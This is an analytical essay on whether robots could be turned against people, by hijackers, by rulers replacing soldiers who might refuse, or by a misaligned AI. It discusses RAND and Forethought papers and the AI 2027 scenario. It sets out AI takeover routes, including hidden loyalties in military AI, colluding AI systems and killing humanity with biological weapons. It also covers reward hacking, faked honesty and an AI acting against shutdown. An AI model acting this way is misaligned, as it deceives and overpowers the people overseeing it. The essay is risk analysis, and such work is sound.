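His main evidence that hands need touch comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel forces in her muscles.

Humanoid makers mostly leave touch out of the training data. Figure planned to teach its robots from videos of people doing everyday tasks, and Tesla had workers wear cameras while they folded T-shirts. When developers steer a robot by hand to record examples, the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, estimated from videos of such projects that the robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel.

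The companies are betting that enough data will make up for this, as it did in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that those successes relied on people who already knew how to capture the right signal. Speech recognition, for example, starts from sound that software has filtered and split into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. No one has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

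The experiment with the matches is good evidence that people rely on touch, but weaker evidence that machines need it. The woman had learned to use her hands with feeling in her fingertips, and had no time to learn to work without it. Brooks also discloses a commercial interest. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they should pay for those if humanoids are coming.

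### Other sensors, better AI and simpler hands

Self-driving cars suggest one way around the problem. Cameras are worse than human eyes in some respects, so engineers added lidar and radar. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, reports the argument that a robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared and other signals. When a reader made a similar point to Brooks, he replied that he has nothing against such solutions. He objects to learning dexterity from ordinary video alone, which is a much narrower claim than the title of his essay makes.

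Another reader pointed out that language models learned to write well without ever seeing or touching the things they write about, although many experts had thought this impossible. Perhaps enough video could similarly teach robots to use their hands. But the reader also noted that the models' text came from the internet, and there is no equivalent store of recorded hand movements.

Brooks's examples are already partly out of date. To show how far robots had to go, he cited Holson's list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months of the list's publication, the American company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks using cameras and simple grippers, and Holson set a harder list. The demonstrations don't show how often the robots fail or whether they could handle a person who resists. But they make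 it riskier to assume that anything a robot hand can't do now will take a decade.

Better AI could also let existing robots do more. A commenter on Inference Magazine's essay notes that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a highly capable AI should manage at least as well. This suggests that if a skilled human operator can make a robot do a task, only its software needs to improve. Tasks that no operator can make it do would require a better body.

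Inference Magazine argues that some limits come from robots' hardware. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding electronic skins and artificial muscles because current sensors are too crude and electric motors work badly at the size of a finger joint. AI could propose better materials and layouts, but someone still has to build the part and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

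Many tasks don't need good hands. People who use a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Lee suggests that owners of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might redesign machines to have bigger knobs. A prison could similarly use wide door handles and serve meals on standard trays.

Brooks's argument is therefore more reassuring about some kinds of harm than others. Gentle restraint and medical care require the abilities he thinks robots lack. Hitting someone, blocking a corridor or pointing a gun requires very few of them, so a captor who doesn't care about injuries could use much cruder robots.

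### How many humanoids there are, and what they cost

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies sold or shipped in 2025 range from about 7,000 to almost 18,000. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and excludes consumer and military machines (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research put installations at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and IDC counted nearly 18,000 robots (Tarre, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, 2026).

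Different definitions of "humanoid" explain some of the disagreement. The federation, for example, does not require legs. But analysts also disagree about individual companies. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000. Smart Analytics Global's estimates, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, are about 8,400 and 5,900.

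The two firms' worldwide totals for those six months are more than 22,000 and about 19,100 humanoids. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The alliance exists to promote the use of humanoids, which is a reason to prefer the two firms' lower figures. Those figures are nearly four times the totals from a year earlier.

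Most of the robots do not yet do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. By its count, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said carmakers were trying out humanoids in single or double digits per plant. For comparison, companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024.

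Forecasts for all of 2026 range from just over 50,000 humanoids (Counterpoint Research) to 90,000 (Bank of America). For 2030, IDC expects more than 510,000 and Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

IDC put revenue for 2025 at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 per robot. The average is low partly because small models sell best. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce. Neither figure includes repairs, spare batteries or the people who look after the robot.

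### How ground robots hold up in Ukraine

Armed forces in Ukraine use uncrewed ground vehicles in much harsher conditions than any warehouse. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the defence minister's claim that Ukrainian forces completed more than 7,000 missions with them in one month. A soldier said one Termit vehicle in his unit made 18 supply trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving. That averages almost five hours per trip, but is only about 12% of the month.

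One officer, however, said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If each robot had an independent 20% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of n robots arrives would be 1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>, so a unit would need to send 14 for a 95% chance. It would need more if the same Russian drone crew or muddy slope could stop several of them.

Crews also lose contact with their vehicles. Starlink satellite links have helped, but units still need backup radios and airborne relays. The officer's failure rate doesn't apply to a robot in a prison corridor, which would face no attack drones or shell craters and could use the building's own network. The rate is more relevant to a force trying to control open country against armed opponents. The Lowy Institute adds that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and urban buildings, where people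 can hide behind doors and furniture.

The robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days had an easier task in one respect than a robot that hauls supplies through mud every day, because a machine that mostly stands still uses less energy and wears out fewer parts.

### How many robots it would take to guard a prison

Suppose a prison has 100 guard posts, each of which needs one robot day and night. A robot works for two hours, charges for two hours, and spends 20% of its total time in repair. It is therefore out of repair 80% of the time and on duty for half of that, so it covers a post 40% of the time. The prison needs

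100 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 250 robots.

At any moment, 100 robots stand guard, 100 charge and 50 are in the workshop. Covering 100 posts for all 168 hours of the week would take 420 human guards working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave.

The prison would need 125 robots if they could swap batteries in a few seconds, but 375 if they ran for one hour and then charged for two.

The 250 robots would cost $6 million at $24,000 each, or $37.5 million at $150,000 each. They would be less than 2% of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in 2025. A government or a large company could therefore probably get enough robots for a single prison.

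The calculation assumes that a robot on duty can do a guard's job, which no current humanoid can do. It also leaves out the technicians who maintain the robots, and who could refuse to work. With 50 machines in the workshop and an average stay of one day, they would have to finish 50 repairs a day. At four hours of labour each, those repairs would take 200 hours of work, or 25 technicians on eight-hour shifts, every day.

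Prisoners would also resist. They could push a robot over, cover its cameras or attack several at once, and a robot broken in a fight would need repair just when the prison needs it. Cutting the electricity would be even more effective. If charging times are evenly spread, the robots on duty have an average of one hour of power left, and those on the chargers have stored about the same. Together they could staff all 100 posts for two hours after the power is cut.

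### Could machines keep themselves running without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that needs no human labour. If everyone died of a plague, such a system could run its power plants, repair its machines, mine raw materials and keep building chips and robots. She considers this a requirement for an AI system to carry out the complete extinction of humanity, but a system would need much less capability to injure or imprison people.

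Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who has reported on robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Lee thinks that no current humanoid has a hand nearly as good as a human's, which can pick things up without crushing them. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger obstacle, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, one advance in AI could make thousands of existing robots much more useful. She is uncertain about hands, though, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million.

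Lee considers repair even more important. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the technology already worked, he suspects that maintenance and low profits slowed their spread.

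The same experience makes him sceptical about rapid growth. He expects going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asks whether he would accept a forecast based on production doubling every year. He agrees that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start.

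If production starts at 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and doubles every year, the cumulative total passes 100 million in 2037. If it triples every year, roughly the growth Counterpoint Research projects for 2026, the total gets there in 2033. These dates would fit Cotra's forecast reasonably well, but they assume that no robot wears out and that customers keep buying. So far, most customers want humanoids for shows and research, and that demand could run out long before 100 million.

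Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Her argument about profit is more convincing for chip factories, where the profits are obvious, than for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on.

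Lee and Cotra agree that an AI system could run a society much earlier if people did the physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole for the 1% of the job a robot cannot do. Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. The number matters because a small group is much easier to coerce or bribe than tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people.

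Cotra bases her forecast on more than humanoid robots. She thinks a superintelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make the quality of robot hands irrelevant. Lee thinks this is possible but could take decades. Neither offers direct evidence, because no such AI exists.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Forethought calls the growth that might follow self-sufficient production an "industrial explosion" and divides it into three stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, much as in the society with earpieces that Cotra and Lee discuss. Better instructions, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs might raise physical output about tenfold, after which people can't work any more efficiently.

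In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build the factories that build more robots. Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would take to double. One method uses US manufacturing, whose buildings and equipment are worth about twice its annual output. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in two years, and perhaps in one year or less if AI ran them better.

The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any physical job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would make construction cheaper. Elsewhere in the same analysis,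 it says the first doublings would take "a few years". The most recent actual doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build whatever their controllers want. Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum speed at which machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is evidence that living things with brains can multiply that fast when supplied with ready-made food, but much weaker evidence that machines could do so while also making computer chips.

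Several things could speed up the second stage. Manufacturers learn as they produce, and Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Governments competing for military power would have a strong reason to pay for more factories, and companies could convert existing car plants before building new ones.

If robots broke down often, robot production would slow, because each generation would spend much of its time repairing the last. A complex factory usually takes a year or two to build, and building it in weeks would cost far more. Shortages of energy or materials could also slow production, and governments could refuse permission for new mines and power plants.

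The five-month figure is especially uncertain because it is based on today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots did the same work. It also assumes a humanoid that can do every manual job as well as a person, which neither Brooks nor Lee expects soon.

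## Could people turn large numbers of robots against a population?

Someone could use thousands of robots against a population without building them. A hijacker could exploit weaknesses in the software of robots that other people have bought. A ruler could give orders to robots that the army and police already own, but those robots would have to be able to do the work of soldiers and obey orders that soldiers might refuse.

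### RAND's hijacking scenario

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what could happen if millions of robots were connected to the internet when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI could look for a flaw that many robots share and use it to send them all malicious instructions. Each robot would then carry out the instructions by itself, navigating the room or street it was in.

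This would remove a limit that Russian drone units faced in Kherson, where every drone in the air needed a pilot. The attacker would not have to get near the victims either. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a treacherous employee, because it is already in the home or factory where its owner put it. How much damage they expect depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
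|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking, extortion | One or a few assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |
| An organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| A hostile state | Threats to leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare |

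The least severe crimes hardly require AGI. A man could frighten his former wife by having a single hijacked drone follow her home every evening.

The largest example in the paper is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the highways to keep out emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs could take a long time if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

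Most of the harm in this example would come from burning fuel and chemicals, so the robots would not need to be strong or skilful. But even after hijacking the vehicles, the attackers would have to obtain a large amount of explosives and load them without the police noticing. The port attack therefore resembles a very large but otherwise ordinary terrorist plot, with robots in place of drivers.

### What a mass hijacking needs

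A mass hijacking works only if many robots are online, share a flaw, can do serious damage, and stay under the attacker's control long enough to do it. The attacker also needs AI that can find the flaw and direct the robots. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and that surveys of AI researchers suggest it may be further off than some company leaders predict.

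There are too few humanoid robots in homes today for an attack on a whole population. Cars and drones are far more common, and a car can easily kill someone. Vermeer and colleagues add mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones together when they estimate how many machines an AI system might use. A small camera drone may therefore count as much as a car, so the total is a poor guide to how much harm the machines could do.

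The variety of machines offers some protection, because a flaw in one company's lawnmowers may not exist in another company's cars. This protection is weaker when different makers buy the same software or chips, or when a few makers dominate. Counterpoint Research estimates that two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, together shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Vermeer and colleagues worry about American dependence on Chinese suppliers for this reason. A maker might not need to find a flaw, because it could send its robots a harmful update, either by choice or on a government's orders.

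In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, showing how quickly a single update can affect machines with thousands of different owners. But crashing a machine is much easier than controlling it. A hijacker who stopped 10,000 cars would cause enormous traffic jams and might delay ambulances. Making the same cars chase pedestrians would require software that could drive them that way.

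Many robots' bodies also limit the damage they could do. As Vermeer and colleagues note, a hacked Roomba is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. Robots without enough onboard computing power to run a large AI model would need a stream of commands sent over a network, and cutting the network would stop them.

Makers can fix a flaw with a software update, but only if they learn of the flaw and the robots install the update. An attacker who had taken over the update system could block the fix. Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices could control most of the risk if companies applied them properly. AI that finds flaws would help defenders too, provided they got to use it before the attacker did.

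Owners can defend themselves more simply by switching the robot off, pushing it over or shutting it in a cupboard. A humanoid kept off its charger would soon run out of battery anyway. These defences are less help to someone who is asleep when the attack begins or inside a moving car. Vermeer and colleagues imagine criminals hijacking a car with their target or the target's family inside. The passengers would be captives for as long as the car kept moving.

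Suppose a country has a million household robots. One company made 40% of them, three quarters of those are online, half of the online ones lack the latest patch, and a tenth of the remainder are strong enough to injure an adult badly. The hijacker could use

1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 15,000 robots.

If each hijacked robot injured one person before its owner stopped it, 15,000 people would need treatment on the same day, which would overwhelm many hospitals. But the robots would be spread across 15,000 homes and their batteries would be running down, so they could not occupy a town or guard a prison. These figures are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. If only one robot in a hundred were strong enough, the hijacker would have 1,500.

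Research cited by Perlo and colleagues has shown that commercial robots are vulnerable to misuse. Known hijackings outside the laboratory have been minor compared with RAND's scenario. In May 2024, for example, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at people through the speakers. A mass attack on people in their homes would require far more capable robots than homes have now. An attack using cars could become possible sooner.

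### How machines could replace soldiers who might refuse

A ruler who already commands an army's robots could turn them against a population without hacking them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Much of the argument also applies to how a ruler could repress people after taking power.

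No dictator can rule alone. He needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out his decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. A ruler who wants protesters shot therefore has to consider whether his soldiers will do it.

Now suppose robots can do everything a soldier does, and they replace the soldiers who might have refused an illegal order. Whether the robots would refuse depends on how people designed and trained them. The designers could make them put the law above any person, but a president could argue that the army's robots should obey its commander-in-chief. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a president might succeed, especially if a war seemed close and the army wanted the robots quickly.

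Mass repression would then need few accomplices. The president could order robots to clear a square without persuading a single officer. A general strike would put less pressure on him if machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power, so he would not have to keep them satisfied.

The three also describe military routes that don't involve open loyalty to a leader. The head of an AI company might hide a loyalty to himself in systems that the army later buys. People with much better hacking AI than anyone else might take over the army's robots, a form of hijacking in which the stolen machines are weapons rather than vacuum cleaners. A company or an official might also secretly build a private force in automated factories.

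All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They focus on systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that also supports the RAND programme behind the hijacking paper, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

A coup would not require robots to replace the whole army. The report points out that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the podcaster Daniel Filan doubted this because two thirds of an army ought to beat one third. Davidson replied, citing Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A tenth of the army might succeed by seizing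 important buildings and announcing victory on the radio, if the other soldiers couldn't find out what their colleagues thought. Davidson thinks 10% of a robot army might also be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

He doesn't expect a president in this position to massacre people, because keeping some appearance of legitimacy would be more useful. Instead, the president would use drones to force protesters to go home, and would dismiss or jail officials who refused to cooperate. The robots would be used to threaten people, and most of those confined could be held in ordinary prisons.

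### Has soldiers' refusal really stopped rulers?

Nennstiel (2025) uses the term "security force disobedience" for a refusal to comply fully with orders to suppress a resistance movement by force. It can be open or covert, as when a soldier deliberately aims too high. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) reports that non-violent campaigns are much more likely to succeed when security forces desert or stand by.

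In *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), on Dawson College's website, Erica Chenoweth explains that she and Maria Stephan reached a similar conclusion after studying more than 100 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* received an erratum in 2026, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

Troops' refusal to obey may not fully explain why campaigns against rulers succeed. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) proposes that two of the strongest influences on troops' loyalty are whether they benefit from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. If soldiers abandon rulers who are already losing, some of those rulers would have fallen anyway, and a simple comparison of campaigns with and without defections would exaggerate how much the defections mattered.

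Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, in *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), examined forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator's survival depended on the army's response to mass protest. They found that the type of regime and the army's history of human rights abuses largely explain whether soldiers attack the protesters or defect. They left out protests that had met little repression, because they assumed that a dictator turns to the army only after the police have failed. Their cases therefore can't show how often police crush a movement without the army's help.

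In the Philippines, soldiers' refusal to attack helped bring down President Ferdinand Marcos. In February 1986, after a disputed election, the defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces turned against him and took refuge in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds surrounded the camps to protect them. A marine commander ordered to shell one of the camps stalled, and helicopter crews sent to attack it landed there and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country on 25 February.

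Remotely operated helicopters might not have helped Marcos, because their pilots could also have refused. Autonomous helicopters programmed to obey him could have attacked. He had lost so much support by then that the attack might not have kept him in power, but it could have killed a great many people.

In China three years later, one commander's refusal did not prevent a massacre because enough other people obeyed. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against protesters. The authorities removed him, later imprisoned him, and sent his troops in under other officers. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way towards Tiananmen Square, and the army killed at least several hundred people in the city.

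Soldiers who refuse to protect a dictator may also want power for themselves. Egypt's army removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then seized power from the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013 (Neu, 2018). A robot army that reliably obeyed the law would remove this danger, but somebody trustworthy would have to decide what the law required.

The premise of the Forethought argument is therefore partly right. Refusal has restrained some rulers, but only when enough people refused at about the same time. Protesters try to bring this about. In Georgia in 2003, they carried long-stemmed roses to show the soldiers guarding parliament that they were unarmed, according to *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*. A robot's camera could detect the roses, but this would protect the protesters only if the robot's designers had programmed it not to attack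 unarmed people.

### Objections to the idea of a robot army

A robot army would still need people to repair it. Suppose a ruler wants to impose a curfew on a city of a million people, with one guard post for every 200 residents. On the same assumptions as the earlier prison example, the 5,000 posts would require 12,500 robots and about 1,750 technicians working five days a week. Covering the same posts with human guards would take 21,000 people working 40 hours a week. The robots would cut the number of people who have to cooperate by a factor of 12, but technicians who refused would be harder to replace than guards, because few people know how to repair a robot.

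Davidson replies that AI could eventually replace these people too. A military government in Ghana gave up power because so much of society stopped cooperating, and he argues that a ruler with powerful enough AI could replace those who refused. His argument holds only if robots can do nearly all physical work, which Timothy B. Lee expects to take decades. Until then the ruler would have to keep the technicians loyal, though 1,750 people are easier to pay and watch than 21,000.

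Robots also need chips, motors and batteries, often from abroad. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with robots would depend less on his own citizens and more on foreign companies, which could refuse to send parts. Filan suggested that AI companies might not sell to countries at risk of a coup. Davidson feared this would only cause a delay, because China would develop powerful AI of its own and sell it to autocracies. A shortage of parts would also take time to have an effect, so it might disable a robot army after a year but would not protect protesters whom the robots attacked in the first week.

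Rival forces could fight back. Davidson's answer is that they would wait to see who was winning, which fits what Singh found about human armies. But soldiers wait partly because they don't want to kill their colleagues, and they might be much less reluctant to shoot at robots. In that respect, a coup by robots could be easier to resist than one by a few battalions of soldiers. The plotters could reduce the defenders' advantage by hacking the army's communications to convince each unit that all the others had already given in.

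Buying robots from several suppliers would make it harder for one person to control them all, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends it. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting any one supplier's machines. With three suppliers and independent chances, the probability that he corrupts all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The probability that he corrupts at least one is much higher:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

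If a small share of the army is enough for a coup, having more suppliers could give a plotter more opportunities. Using several suppliers protects people only if the other robots, or human soldiers, will stop the corrupted robots. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control each robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Forethought adds that three suppliers are no safer than one if they all use the same company's AI to design their robots, because a single hidden loyalty or flaw could affect every machine.

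Davidson doubts that a company could easily hide its control over a whole army, because hundreds of AI systems would run hundreds of kinds of equipment and the military would be looking for foreign sabotage. A president has less to hide, because he can openly demand that the robots obey him.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that repression already works without robots. China's government suppressed the 1989 protests without them, and many dictators have kept power for decades with human police. Robots would make less difference in countries where soldiers already obey orders to shoot than in countries where they would probably refuse. Davidson puts the United States in the second group because its soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution.

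Even a very large human security force can fail to keep a government in power. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for about every 180 citizens, but Communist rule still collapsed. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* cites East Germany as a case where the army stayed in its barracks. Robots deployed in the army's place might have kept the government in power longer, as long as people maintained them.

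Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The estimate includes coups carried out through propaganda and legal manoeuvres, without robots, so the chance of a president turning robots on the public should be lower. He also thought autocracies such as China and Russia were at greater risk because their leaders already face fewer obstacles.

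### What each route needs, and what it could achieve

Small hijackings need no advanced AI, but RAND's mass attack scenario does, because the attacker has to break into many systems at once and direct robots in thousands of places. A ruler can begin with much simpler technology by hiring people to operate machines remotely. To replace those operators, he would need robots with the judgement and physical skill of soldiers. To replace the technicians as well, he would need something close to Cotra's self-sufficient AI. Replacing all of these people is therefore more technically demanding than RAND's mass attack, but a ruler could hurt a great many people before getting that far.

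Only the ruler could realistically keep a population confined. He controls prisons, power stations and repair shops, can pay people to bring food, and can make it a crime to damage his robots. A hijacker might kill thousands of people in a day and still be unable to hold a hundred for a week, because he has none of these advantages. The robots he steals stand in other people's buildings, and their owners and makers will be trying to stop the robots within minutes.

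The exception is someone who hijacks a government's own robots. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a president, opposed by the legislature, who uses secret hacking tools to disable some of his own army's machines and impose martial law with the rest. He would gain control of both the robots and the bases that charge and repair them. This would work only if the army had already replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous robots, which no army has done.

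There are much stronger precursors for a ruler using robots against the population than for a mass hijacking. One is Russia's drone campaign against civilians in Kherson, although those civilians lived on the other side of a front line and every drone had a pilot who could in principle have refused. The pilots attacked anyway, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on human refusal as a safeguard.

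## Could an AI system turn robots against people on its own?

Machine-initiated harm is harm that an AI system chooses as a means to its own goal. It doesn't require a person who wants people hurt, such as a hijacker or a dictator. No public record describes an AI system injuring someone with a robot for this reason, so the case for expecting it rests mostly on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

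### The argument in five steps

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone builds a highly capable AI system that pursues goals over months or years.
2. The system is misaligned, so its goals differ from those its developers intended.
3. People stand in its way, because they can switch it off or because they use things it needs.
4. It gains physical means to act against them, such as robots and factories.
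5. People fail to stop it.

Companies have a commercial reason to build such a system, because an AI that can run a business for a year is worth far more than one that only answers questions about it.

An AI system's goals could turn out wrong because developers don't write them into the system directly. They reward behaviour they like during training and hope that the system learns the right lesson. For example, suppose a household robot is rewarded whenever its camera sees a tidy floor. Pushing the toys under the bed earns the same reward as putting them away, so the robot may learn to hide the mess. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, applies the same reasoning to honesty. The developers in the scenario can reward honest answers only where somebody can check them, so the training can't distinguish an honest system from one that only appears honest.

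People can get in the way of almost any goal an AI system has, because it can't fetch coffee, win a war or cure a disease if they switch it off. Staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power are useful for very different goals, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. This pattern applies even if the system doesn't value its own survival.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usefulness of staying switched on proves much less than people think. A system may have many goals, and one could be respect for what people want, which might outweigh the advantage of avoiding shutdown. A catastrophe would also defeat many ordinary goals. For example, an AI that wants to sell as many books as possible would lose its customers if it killed them. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the system gives human welfare no weight or too little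 to change its decision. This may be true of some future system, but it has to be argued for separately.

The argument that an AI system could turn robots against people does not assume that the system hates them or is conscious. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without resentment, and a builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest usually has nothing against ants. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their fictional AI's concern for people with most people's concern for insects. A machine with no inner life could carry out the same plan as one with feelings, although whether an AI has feelings would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it. In *R.U.R.*, by contrast, Gall blames the revolt on his own changes, which made the robots more like people and left them hating everything human.

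### What the robots do in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company through an AI race with China. It has two endings. In the happier one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the company carries on despite finding signs that its most advanced system is working against it.

That system designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. By 2028 the successor is far more capable than any person and advises much of the US government. It persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI plans the factories. People who have lost their jobs move there for high salaries and follow the AI's instructions through their phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the zones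 produce a million robots a month. That is more than 60 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in all of 2025, although the scenario's robots would not all be humanoids.

In the scenario, the two AI systems make a secret deal in 2029, and a new system that shares both their goals replaces them. Robots do nearly all the useful work, and most people live comfortably on a generous income. The AI waits, because every additional factory makes its success more certain. By 2030 it is running out of room. For about three months it builds around people, then kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines, and robots scan the victims' brains and store copies.

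Robots therefore do very little of the killing in this story. They matter mainly because they do ordinary work that the AI would otherwise need people for. If the AI had killed everybody in 2027, nobody would have kept its power stations running. By 2030 it no longer needs people for this and is close to what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The AI also doesn't imprison anyone, and people live in their own homes until it kills them.

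In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's early predictions and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but the best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

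In the scenario, AI goes from being able to do all programming to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moves its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group assessed its own predictions, but it published each numerical prediction with its outcome, so others can check the assessment.

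The grades cover only 2025, when the scenario has no robot factories and no takeover. They are evidence about how fast software is improving, but a forecaster could be right about programming tests and revenue and still be wrong about whether an AI would kill people.

### A scenario in which nobody plans the deaths

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. In one of them, "Unintentional Omnicide", no one aims to wipe out humanity.

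The scenario begins with humanoid assistants that do laundry, accounting and deliveries. People like them, partly because they listen patiently and keep secrets. Campaigners argue that the robots are sentient and that owning them is slavery, and more and more places grant them legal rights. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all paid work, and humans become a minority of consumers and voters.

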